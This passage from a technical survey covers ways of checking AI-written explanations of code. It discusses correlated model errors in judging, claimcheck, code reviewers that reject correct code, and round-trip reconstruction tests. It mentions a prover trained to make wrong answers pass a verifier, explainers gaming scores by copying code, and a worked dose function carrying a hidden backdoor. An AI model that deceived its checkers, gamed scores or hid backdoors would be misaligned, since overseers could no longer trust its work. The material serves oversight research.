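Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with 130 models and a measure that allows for accuracy. It builds on an older measure called error consistency:

*k* = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would overlap on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions by chance. If they actually overlap on 91%, then *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, *k* equals *r*. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each answer. By this measure, the more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included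 only models from different developers.

Both studies use multiple-choice questions and older models, so we can't take a value of *r* from them for current models' explanations of code. But if the trend has continued, it may be hardest to find an independent second model for the best current explainers.

Similar errors affect models that judge other models' work. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models' answers. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was particularly large for models from the judge's own company.

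Earlier studies found that models favour their own output, and the usual remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues show that this may not be enough. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between the judge and the model it judged, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that this correlation does not establish that similarity causes the favouritism.

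The fact that two models come from different companies is poor evidence that they are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point, noting that companies train on overlapping public data, build some models from common predecessors, and evaluate them on the same tests. It recommends measuring the correlation between models and measuring it again whenever a model changes.

A developer can use the mutation test to estimate *r*, the correlation between two explainers' misses. Both explainers get the same mutants, and the developer calculates *s*, the share of the first explainer's misses that the second also misses. If both have the same miss rate *p*, then *r* = (*s* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). For example, if the first explainer misses 22 of 150 changes and the second misses 11 of those 22, *r* is about 0.41. But with only 22 misses, that result is consistent with any correlation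 from about 0.2 to 0.6. A useful measurement needs several hundred mutants, or harder ones that produce more misses.

### Hiding the requirement from the explainer

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of different information. It describes a tool of the same name that explains formal contracts, not ordinary code. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a contract states what a method requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. The verifier can prove that the method's code meets the contract for every possible input, but it cannot check whether the contract specifies the right behavior. For example, if the contract for a list-sorting method guarantees only that the output is in increasing order, a method that always returns an empty list meets it.

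One could show a model the requirement and the contract together and ask whether they match. The risk is that a model that has just read "sort a list" will expect the contract to describe sorting and read it that way. The tool therefore splits the task between two models:

1. The first model receives the contract without the requirement and describes in English what the contract guarantees.
2. The second model, the judge, receives the requirement and this description, and decides whether they promise the same thing. It does not see the contract.

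In one example, the requirement asks for a method called remove_front that removes the first element of an array and returns the rest. The contract reads:

`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

In Dafny, `a[i..j]` contains the elements from position i up to but not including position j, so the contract guarantees that the result `c` contains everything in `a` except the last element. If `a` is 5, 6, 7, then `c` must be 5, 6 under the contract but 6, 7 under the requirement. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", although the method's name, which was included in its input, suggested otherwise. The judge compared this description with the requirement and reported that the contract removes the wrong element.

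In the mutation test, GPT-4's summary of the altered get_min method followed the misleading name. The two cases used different models and different kinds of text, so the hidden requirement may not account for the whole difference. But they show the error that this approach is meant to prevent.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and a formal text. The 362 Dafny pairs came from textbook programs. The rest came from competition mathematics problems stated in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which are languages for machine-checked proofs. The requirement and the formal text did not match in 1,380 pairs, usually because one had been altered by the researchers or in an earlier benchmark.

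A judge could score well on a test like this just by spotting which texts someone had edited. To prevent that, the researchers included 1,029 controls, in which they rewrote the formal text without changing its meaning, for example by merging two guarantees into one with "and". The correct verdict on a control is that it still matches. For Dafny and Lean, software proved that each rewrite preserved the meaning. For the other two languages, the researchers used logical rules that always preserve it.

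The table gives macro recall, the average of the share of matching pairs the method accepts and the share of mismatched pairs it rejects. A method that accepted every pair would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every row.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
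| Single call, plus a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the formal text | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The second row is the fairer comparison because claimcheck's judge receives the same list. The tool gains 4.2 to 6.0 points over that row. The list does not seem to have served as an answer key, because removing some of the rewrites that had produced the controls changed the scores by at most 0.8 points.

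Other variations show more clearly where the gain comes from. When the first model could see the requirement, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of mismatches the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of matching pairs it accepted held steady or rose, as would be expected if the requirement had influenced the description. Since nothing else changed, this is the strongest evidence here for withholding information. Skipping the description lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.0 points relative to the version in the third row. Letting the judge see the formal text as well as its description also lowered the score, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

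Most of the gain, however, came from fewer false alarms, and a reader looking for faults may care more about missed mismatches. On Dafny, claimcheck caught slightly more mismatches than the single call with the list (94.5% against 92.3%). On Lean it caught fewer (88.4% against 95.9%), missing about 77 of the 665 mismatches, while the single call missed about 27. If missing a mismatch is much worse than raising a false alarm, the single call was the better choice for Lean.

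The advantage also depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the test with other judges, letting each judge see the formal text as well. With two weaker judges, the tool gained between 6 and 28 points over a plain single call. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, it gained at most 4 points over the plain call and was within a point of the single call with the list. Gemini's single call with the list scored between 92.2% and 95.6%, better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full claimcheck procedure in all four languages. A developer who can afford a better judge should therefore try that first. The researchers did not test Gemini with the formal text hidden from the judge, which had worked better for Sonnet.

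Using Gemini for both steps changed the scores by at most 1.1 points. The two steps evidently don't need different models to work well together, at least with a model this strong.

Translating into English before judging does not always help. In an earlier comparison that Amster and colleagues cite, judging model-written Lean statements through an English translation scored 0.65 on a common accuracy measure, while showing the judge both texts scored 0.85.

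The claimcheck tests used only single contracts or theorem statements, short enough to read at a glance. The researchers removed the code of each Dafny method before the test. A developer could try the same procedure on code by having one model describe a function without seeing its comments or the request, then having a second model compare that description with the request. But the results do not show how well this would work. A contract states its guarantee directly, whereas a model explaining a function has to work out what many steps do together, and has more chances to leave something out if the function is long.

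Even a perfect result would show only that the program matches the request. If the request for the medical program contained the wrong dose limit, every explainer could describe the program correctly and every judge could approve it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar point about groups of models, which cannot check the specification they use as their standard.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

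A developer often gives the second model both the request and the code, and asks it to judge whether the code meets the request, explain its verdict and fix any fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking for an explanation can make the verdicts worse, even though it gives the developer something to check and might seem likely to make the model more careful.

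Five models received matching pairs of correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks, and each model judged every solution under three prompts. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third added a request for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows the results on HumanEval, a widely used set of Python tasks.

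| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: with explanation | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | Faulty code accepted: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
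| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Every model rejected more correct code and accepted less faulty code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. GPT-4o rejected 43 correct solutions with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest, while the number of faulty ones it accepted fell from 4 to none. The effect of an explanation alone was less consistent, since Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly less correct code with it.

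The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the verdicts can't have changed because the model wrote out its reasoning first. The request for an explanation or a fix seems to have been enough to suggest a fault.

A reviewer that accepts no faulty code is less useful if it also rejects a lot of correct code. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are faulty and GPT-4o performs as it did on HumanEval. When it gives only a verdict, it rejects about 49 faulty functions and 249 correct ones, so one rejection in six is right. When it also gives an explanation and a fix, it rejects all 50 faulty functions and about 695 correct ones, so only one rejection in fifteen is right. A developer who has to investigate 745 rejections will probably start to dismiss them.

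Most of these models are old, and current ones may do better. But the tasks were short and clearly described, which ought to favour the reviewers.

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 of the model's explanations for mistaken rejections. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it, and in 14% it invented a requirement. The developer can test an objection by asking for a specific input on which the code fails and the expected result, then running the code. If the code gives that result, the developer can discard the objection. To catch an invented requirement, the developer must also check that the expected result follows from the request. Jin and Chen propose a similar automatic filter, which runs both the original program and the model's proposed fix against tests.

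It is also better to have the second model describe the code than to rely on its verdict alone. If the model writes "The dose is halved only if age is at least 18", a reader who knows that the request mentioned all patients can notice the mismatch, even if the model then approves the program.

### Training for a different reward

Training the second model with a different reward from the first has a shorter track record. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Part of the training used programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs, so the researchers knew which bugs it should find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

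In another experiment the same year, OpenAI rewarded a model for writing easily checked solutions to school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, learned two roles. In the first, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in the second, for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. As training progressed, people with limited time became better at checking solutions from the first role but worse at spotting errors in those from the second. By contrast, training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check.

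The deceptive role resembles an author that hides a backdoor and describes the program as harmless. The result suggests that training against a checker could make such an author more persuasive, so a developer should not train the author against the explainer that will later check its work.

Neither experiment tested descriptions of long programs. Companies have since begun using model reviewers in ordinary software development. Anthropic's retrospective analysis of its own reviewer does not show how much a different reward contributes, because it does not compare the reviewer with an otherwise identical model trained differently.

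## Rebuilding the program from its explanation

A language model can test a single explanation of a program by using it, so the reader doesn't have to work out which of two explanations is right. In a round trip, one model explains a program, and a second model, which sees only the explanation, writes a new program from it. If the explanation includes everything that affects the program's behaviour, the new program should do the same as the original when both run on the same inputs. The test only compares the two programs, so nobody needs to know the correct output.

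For example, a model given only GPT-4's false summary of the altered get_min method would write a method that returns the smallest item of a heap, but the altered method returns the last item. Running both methods on a heap of several different items would expose the error. A round trip can also reveal omissions, because the rebuilt program may differ from the original where the explanation leaves out behaviour.

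### The LINT score

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used round trips to score programs that play a game. A search procedure had generated most of these programs. Earlier papers had described such programs as interpretable on the strength of a few examples, and the researchers wanted a cheap way to test that. Their score is called LINT, for "LLM-based interpretability", and it uses GPT-4 in three roles:

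1. The explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in English.
2. The verifier checks the explanation for programming jargon and keywords from the language. If it finds any, the explainer writes another explanation.
3. The reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes a new program.

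For a set *Π* of *n* programs, the score is

LINT(*Π*, *B*) = (1/*n*) · Σ *B*(*π*, *π′*), where *π′* = *R*(*E*(*π*, *G*, *C*), *G*)

Here *π* is the original program and *π′* the rebuilt one. *E* is the explainer, *R* the reconstructor, *G* the description of the language and *C* a list of constraints on the explanation. *B* measures how similarly the two programs behave, on a scale from 0 to 1.

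The constraints allow numbers but forbid jargon and line-by-line description. Without these constraints, the explainer could dictate the program. For example, if the program were a neural network, the explainer could list all the weights and the reconstructor could copy them. This would earn a perfect score without helping anyone understand the network any better.

Because a model's output varies, the reconstructor writes five programs from each explanation, and only the one most similar to the original counts. This scoring is generous, because a person who reads the explanation forms only one idea of the program. If a single attempt had a 30% chance of matching the original, at least one of five independent attempts would match 83% of the time.

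### What the scores showed

The researchers first tried ten plain C programs for tasks such as computing factorials, sorting and playing tic-tac-toe. The reconstructor produced a correct program every time, for a score of 1.0. The score was 0.0 for ten programs that do the same tasks but won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. In explaining one of these programs, GPT-4 referred to items marked as "greater than normal", which has no clear meaning.

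This contrast is less informative than it looks because GPT-4 can write a factorial program from the word "factorial" alone. A perfect score may therefore show only that the explainer recognised the task. The game-playing programs are a better test because they have no textbook version.

MicroRTS is a small strategy game in which two players collect resources, put up buildings and train units to fight. Bashir and colleagues chose 20 programs from about 1,000 that the search procedure had produced for one map, and had each play ten opponents. They measured how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original in the same situation, and how often it got the same result against the same opponent. They then added lines with no effect on play to the originals and repeated the test.

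| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the explanation | 0.940 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Program from the same pool with the most similar code | 0.799 | 0.600 |
| Random program from the same pool | 0.733 | 0.615 |
| Random program for a different map | 0.564 | 0.470 |

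The baseline for the 0.940 is 0.733, the score for a random program from the same pool. Much of any match consists of workers collecting resources, so even programs with different strategies often choose the same action. The explanations raised the score about 78% of the way from that baseline to perfect agreement.

Useless code does not change what a program does, so it would not have made a perfect explainer any less accurate. With 23 useless lines, however, the rebuilt programs were no better than a random program from the pool at choosing the original's action, and worse at matching its results. Scores for ten programs that people had written in Java fell less, from 0.98 to 0.92 and then 0.85, possibly because GPT-4 already knew Java but had to learn the game's own language from the prompt. These results are a reason to remove dead code from a generated program before asking for an explanation.

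In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis later averaged the five attempts instead of taking the best. Agreement in actions was then only 0.721 for the original MicroRTS programs, 0.646 with a little useless code added and 0.578 with more. They also used a new sample of 20 programs, so the averaging may not explain the whole difference from 0.940. But in another task, where a robot searches a maze, one rebuilt program behaved exactly like the original, while the average over repeated attempts was 0.626.

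### A rebuilt program that matched by luck

Bashir and colleagues describe one ten-line program in detail. It runs at every step of the game and tries each instruction on each of the player's units. Once a unit has an action, later instructions can't change it, and each new unit or building uses up resources. The instructions that run first can therefore use resources before later ones do.

The original program puts the instruction to train two workers in an inner loop at the top. This loop goes through all the units before anything else happens, so the player's resources go to workers first. The rebuilt program puts the instruction in the main loop, where another part of the program could spend the resources on fighters before the loop reaches the base, which trains workers.

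The two programs nevertheless behaved identically on all of the researchers' measures. The player trains workers at the start of the game, when it has no barracks to train fighters and too few resources to build one. It has nothing else to spend the resources on, so the order makes no difference.

Whether the two programs behave the same depends on how the game begins. If an opponent killed a worker later, when the player had a barracks, the original would replace the worker first, but the rebuilt program might buy fighters. The programs could also behave differently on a map with more starting resources.

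The explainer's prompt described the order of priorities as the most important part of the explanation. The explanation mentions worker training before the other tasks but never makes clear that it takes precedence over them. The test did not detect this failure, because the reconstructor's prompt included an instruction to leave an action in the main loop if unsure, and worker training ended up there.

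The reconstructor also supplied details that the explanation lacks. Each training instruction specifies where the new unit appears. The original puts workers above the building, heavy fighters on the side towards the enemy and light fighters to the left. The rebuilt program uses the same three directions, though the explanation mentions none of them. The language offers five directions, so a random guess would get all three right about once in 125 attempts, and the chance of doing so at least once in five attempts is about 4%. The reconstructor may have chosen conventional values, but a person who had only the explanation would not know them.

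### What the second model can guess

A tester can check how much the explanation contributes by asking the reconstructor to write the program without it. Bashir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the map and asked for a program that plays well. The best of five attempts matched the original's results 42% of the time, compared with 84% when GPT-4 had the explanation. The explanations helped, but the comparison doesn't show which details came from them.

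Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, built this control into their measure. They wanted to compare models' coding ability without paying people to write test problems. A model describes a piece of code *x*, and the same model then writes new code *x̂* from the description. With *d* descriptions and *b* new programs from each, round-trip correctness is

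RTC(*x*) ≈ (1/(*d* · *b*)) · Σ Σ sim(*x̂*, *x*)

where sim is 1 if the new code passes all the tests for the original and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers then replaced the description with an empty instruction, "TODO: Implement", and measured how far the score fell. They call this difference the forward lift.

On HumanEval, the set of short Python tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 34.8%, with a forward lift of 19.6 points. It therefore rebuilt 15.2% of the functions with no description at all, probably helped by names such as `is_palindrome`. For the weakest model, the description made no real difference. Current models are much better at writing code and can presumably guess more, so this control matters more now.

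Some simple arithmetic shows how guessing weakens a pass. Suppose an explanation includes a particular behaviour with probability *c*. If it does, the reconstructor reproduces the behaviour with probability *w*. If it doesn't, the reconstructor guesses the behaviour with probability *g*. When the rebuilt program has the behaviour, the probability that the explanation included it is

*cw* / (*cw* + (1 − *c*)*g*)

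Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 70% and *w* is 95%. A match raises the probability from 70% to 98% if the behaviour is unusual and *g* is 5%, but only to 71% if the behaviour is so conventional that *g* is 90%.

A developer can take advantage of this by making the program less conventional. For example, they could change a dose limit from 40 mg to 37 mg in a copy of the medical program and run the round trip on the copy. If the rebuilt program has a limit of 37 mg, the explanation almost certainly included that number.

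### What the comparison can miss

In one of Allamanis and colleagues' examples, the code keeps a list of the most recent items and a count of each. When the list is full, it reduces the count of the oldest item. Gemini Pro described the code three times. One description was correct, one was wrong, and one left out the condition that the list must be full. The code written from that third description also lacked the condition and failed the tests. One of the three attempts passed, so the score was 1/3. The researchers often saw descriptions that left out an important part of the logic.

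The test caught this omission because the project's own tests covered the condition, which is often not the case. When Allamanis and colleagues took pieces of code from open-source projects, they chose only code that ran during the project's tests. They still had to discard about 40% of the pieces because deleting them did not change any test result. An explanation that omitted such a piece could pass the test.

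A developer can do better by running both programs on a large number of generated inputs, but this will usually miss a rare difference. Suppose the medical program contains a backdoor that affects only one of the 3.2 million possible patients calculated earlier. If the explanation leaves out the backdoor, the rebuilt program won't have it, but testing both programs on 10,000 random patients would reveal the difference only 0.3% of the time.

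### How much behaviour gets lost

Errors in round trips can also help in choosing tests. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses the rebuilt programs as mutants to find out which tests are worth having. Four tests chosen this way found about four times as many faults as four chosen with ordinary mutants.

Researchers took 40 faulty functions from five Python projects and had GPT-4o-mini describe and rebuild each one ten times. When the prompt asked for a precise description, only 2% of the rebuilt programs were indistinguishable from the original in the tests. When it asked for a broad description of the function's purpose, 0.25% were.

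One function turns text into a comment by putting `#` in front of it, followed by a space unless the text begins with one of six characters, including `!`. The description mentioned punctuation but didn't list the characters, so the reconstructor chose `-`, `=` and `*`. Given "!x", the original returns "#!x" and the rebuilt function returns "# !x". On many systems, a script begins with `#!` to show which program should run it, and the extra space would stop that from working.

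A rebuilt function that differed in a single test counted as different, so the 2% does not mean that descriptions lose 98% of a function's behaviour. LINT, by contrast, gives credit for every action that matches. About a third of the rebuilt functions crashed, and the researchers suspect that some depended on other parts of the project that GPT-4o-mini could not see. The originals also contained bugs, so some rebuilt functions may have differed because they were correct. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better. Still, few descriptions preserved everything the tests could detect, even though each covered only a single function.

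### Copying the code into the explanation

An explainer can get a perfect score by repeating the code instead of explaining it as instructed, because the reconstructor then copies the code back. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely with ordinary models, but they warn that it could arise naturally in a model trained to maximise the score. Bashir and colleagues also advise against using LINT as a training target, because the explainer might learn to disregard the constraints.

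To limit copying, LINT's verifier rejects jargon, and Allamanis and colleagues allow at most 128 characters per description, but neither limit prevents it entirely. The pieces of code from open-source projects were 32 to 384 characters long, so some would have fitted into the description whole. An explainer could also avoid jargon and still restate every operation in English. That text might be completely faithful, but it would help the reader little more than the code itself.

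### Errors that cancel out

The explainer and the reconstructor can also make matching mistakes. Suppose the medical program applies a rule to patients younger than 12. The explainer writes "children up to 12", and the reconstructor reads the phrase as excluding 12-year-olds. The rebuilt program is then correct, but a doctor reading the explanation would probably think the rule includes 12-year-olds. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) also warns that errors shared by the two translations can leave a false claim in place, and recommends checking separately whether the code is correct.

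Using different models for the two roles should make such matches less common, though models share many errors. It can also introduce failures that have little to do with the description's accuracy, because the second model may misinterpret a description that the first would interpret correctly. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both roles partly for this reason.

An error made before the round trip begins is harder to catch. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) had models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules from English into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent in every possible case. This comparison is much stronger than running tests and would catch a backdoor that affected one patient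 in 3.2 million. But if the first translation drops a condition from the rule, both formulas can lack it and still be equivalent.

The same thing can happen with a generated program, which is a model's translation of somebody's request. If the model left out a condition that was in the request, a faithful explanation of the program leaves it out too, and so does the rebuilt program, so the round trip succeeds even though the original program is wrong.

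In Amrollahi and colleagues' tests, about 16% of the rules that passed seemed to have changed in meaning, compared with about 29% of those that failed. A small language model made these judgements by comparing each original rule with its back-translation, so the percentages are approximate. A pass was some evidence that the translation was faithful, but far from proof. How well these figures apply to ordinary code is unknown.

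### Interpreting a pass or a failure

A pass shows that the explanation, together with whatever the reconstructor could guess, was enough to reproduce the program's behaviour on the inputs tried. This is good evidence that the explanation covers the hard-to-guess behaviour those inputs exercised, but weak evidence that it covers conventional details and almost no evidence that it covers rare cases. A pass is not evidence that the program does what its users wanted.

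A failure doesn't show where the error is. The explanation may be false or incomplete, or the reconstructor may have made a mistake with a good explanation. Asking a model to find the source of the error is risky. When Amrollahi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to identify which translation had gone wrong, it picked the first one in 84% of the failed traffic rules. After they removed an instruction to check the translations in order, it picked the first in only 9%. *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that also uses a model to make this decision and to compare the programs, without running either program.

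The developer can usually find out why a rebuilt program differs from the original by taking one input on which their outputs differ and working out from the explanation what the output should be. If the explanation implies the original's output, the reconstructor made the mistake. If it implies a different output, the explanation is false. If it doesn't determine the output, it is missing something. One failure on a specific input can therefore be more useful than a high score, because the developer can use it to find a sentence to correct or a gap to fill.

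### Model readers and human readers

A model may understand an explanation that a person doesn't. The reconstructor in LINT receives a full description of the programming language, has extensive knowledge of strategy games and doesn't tire. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a program can therefore score well and still be hard for its intended readers to understand, or score badly because the model lacks knowledge that those readers have.

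Two studies compared LINT scores with people's understanding of the programs, with 60 participants for MicroRTS and 33 for the robot tasks. Participants read a program, rated how interpretable it was and picked the video that showed its behaviour. LINT's correlation with the ratings was 0.278 for MicroRTS and 0.447 for the robot tasks. Its correlation with correct video choices was only 0.126 and 0.204. One robot program scored 0.012, but 56% of participants picked the right video. Some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out.

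LINT still did better than asking GPT-4 to rate the programs directly. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.02 for the robot tasks and −0.16 for MicroRTS. But the participants read the programs, not the explanations, so the studies do not show whether an explanation with a high score helps readers.

Text that works well as an instruction to a model may be a poor explanation. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a spreadsheet tool that turns a user's request into code, then turns the code back into a request that would reliably produce the same code. In a study with 24 people, the tool helped users learn how to phrase requests. The researchers distinguish such a request from an explanation, which could summarise the code, go into more detail or use a picture. They found that the two purposes placed conflicting demands on the wording.

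The round trip suits explanations written for a model better than those written for a person. *SONAR* (2026), for example, uses regenerated code to score summaries that other language models will read. For a human reader, a developer can give the prediction test suggested for conversations to a colleague who has seen only the explanation. If the rebuilt program produces the right outputs for the chosen inputs but the colleague predicts them incorrectly, the explanation was good enough for the model but not for the person who has to rely on it.

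## Turning an explanation into claims that can be checked

A round trip tests an explanation as a whole, so when it fails, the developer still has to find the faulty sentence. A developer can instead test each statement in the explanation against the original program. The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Sort the claims by kind.
3. Check each claim by a method that suits its kind.
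4. List the code that no claim covers.

Splitting an explanation into separate claims matters because one sentence can mix statements that need different checks. For example, "The program gives no cough medicine to children under two, who are at greater risk of side effects" describes the program's behaviour and gives a reason for it. A test of the program could refute the description but not the reason. If a developer tests the sentence as a unit, a pass may seem to confirm both.

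### Kinds of claim

| Kind | Example | Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on a given input | "A four-year-old of 20 kg with healthy kidneys gets 200 mg" | Run the program on that input | The claim is true |
| Behaviour on all inputs | "No patient gets more than 300 mg" | Random tests, or a proof | Tests: none of the inputs tried is a counterexample. Proof: the claim is true |
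| Structure | "Only this function writes the file" | Static analysis, which examines the code without running it | The claim is true of everything the analysis can see |
| Purpose | "The limit protects the liver" | None in the code | Nothing |

Running the program on one input shows whether a claim about its behavior on that input is true. One counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs, but passing tests confirm such a claim only if they cover every possible input.

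Tools have checked claims about structure since at least 2007, when a program called iComment extracted rules about locks from programmers' comments and compared them with the code. Locks stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. But static analysis has limits. A search for every function that writes to a file can miss one that builds the file's name while it runs, and it can't find a different program that writes to the same file.

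The evidence for a claim about purpose usually lies outside the program. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, give an example from a Java library for compressed files. According to GPT-3's comment, one Java method allowed any compression method on a certain list, but the developers' own comment named only four supported ones. Neither the Java method nor the class around it contained that restriction, so a model given only the code could not have inferred it.

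Some sentences fit none of these kinds and are too vague to test. "Handles errors gracefully", for example, has to be restated as something like "returns an empty list if the file is missing". If the explainer can't restate a sentence like this, the developer should treat it as unverified.

### Five claims about a ten-line function

Suppose the medical program contains this function:

```
def dose(age, weight, kidney):
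    if age == 999 and weight == 999:
        return 400
    if age < 24:
        return 0
    mg = weight
    if kidney:
        mg = weight / 2
    write_log(min(mg, 300))
    return min(mg, 300)
```

Age is in months and weight is in units of 100 g, so a 20 kg child has a weight of 200. Both values run from 0 to 999, and the registration form enters 999 when a value is missing. The standard dose is 10 mg per kg, or 1 mg per unit of weight. `min` returns the smaller of two numbers, which limits the dose to 300 mg. A patient with neither value on record gets a fixed 400 mg.

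An explainer describes the function in five claims.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A four-year-old of 20 kg with healthy kidneys gets 200 mg | Run `dose(48, 200, False)` | True |
| Kidney disease halves the dose | Run random patients with and without kidney disease | False, and a few tests reveal it |
| No patient gets more than 300 mg | Run random patients | False, but 10,000 tests will probably all pass |
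| Only this function writes to the dose log | Search the program for other calls to `write_log` and other uses of the log file | True if the search finds none |
| The 300 mg limit protects the liver | None in the code | Unknown |

The claim about kidney disease is false because the function applies the limit after halving the dose. An 80 kg adult gets 300 mg with or without kidney disease. The error would show up in about 68% of random patients, so two or three tests are normally enough to find it.

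The claim about the 300 mg limit is false only for patients with neither age nor weight recorded. If a tester draws both values at random, the chance that both are missing is one in a million. The probability that 10,000 random tests include such a patient is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1%. The tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including one.

The tester could find this fault more quickly. The function has only two million possible inputs, so a computer that runs 1,000 a second could try them all in about half an hour. The tester could also try every combination of the smallest and largest values, which takes eight runs and includes the faulty case. If one patient in 500 arrives with neither value recorded, running the function on 10,000 past records would almost certainly reveal the fault too. The one-in-a-million figure depends on how the tester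 chooses inputs, and the fault could affect patients much more often.

### Translating a claim into a check

Someone has to turn each English claim into code. For a long explanation, a language model will usually do this, so the developer depends on a model again. Suppose the model translates "No patient gets more than 300 mg" into a test that uses ages and weights from 0 to 998, because 999 isn't a real age. The test would then pass, even if the developer ran it on every input in that range. The test is short enough to read, but a person could easily miss the mistake.

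Kang and colleagues were early to study tests that a model writes from comments. They had three models comment on 180 Java methods and found inaccurate statements in at least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. Nine existing ways of detecting bad comments, including asking GPT-3 directly, had no significant relationship with accuracy. They then had GPT-3 list the testable properties in each of its own comments and write three tests for each property. The only parts of the tested method that GPT-3 saw were the comment, name and inputs, because the method's code might have influenced the tests.

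Their scoring treats each test result as evidence. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and *p*₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. A pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by *p*₁/*p*₂, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂). If *p*₁ is 90% and *p*₂ is 70% (numbers chosen for illustration), a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and a failure divides them by 3, so it takes five passes to outweigh one failure. In the experiments, the score worked best when a failure counted for more than ten passes, since a comment can be mostly right and still contain one false statement.

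The score was a weak guide to a comment's accuracy. It ranked an accurate comment above one that misdescribed behaviour about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some tests failed even though the comment was right. For example, one comment stated that a method was no longer supported and might be removed. GPT-3 generated a test checking that calling the method had no effect, which failed because the method still worked.

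*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) filters out many such tests. A model uses the documentation to write tests and, separately, a new version of the code. The tool reports an error only if the original code fails a test that the new code passes. It also discards the result if the new code fails any test that the original passes, since the new code is then probably wrong.

One of their examples comes from a widely used Java library. According to the documentation, a method that checks whether a text begins with a given string ignores case, but the method is case-sensitive. The error is hard to see in the method's own code because the comparison happens several calls deeper in the program. Running the method on "HELLO World!" and "hell" reveals it immediately.

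With GPT-4.1-mini, 88% of the tool's reports were right when half of the descriptions were wrong, but the tool found only 21% of the 71 known errors. When 10% were wrong, which is more realistic, 39% of its reports were right. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors, because the researchers assumed that most of the other descriptions were accurate. Asking the same model directly whether a description matched the code produced alarms that were right only 10% to 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random alarms.

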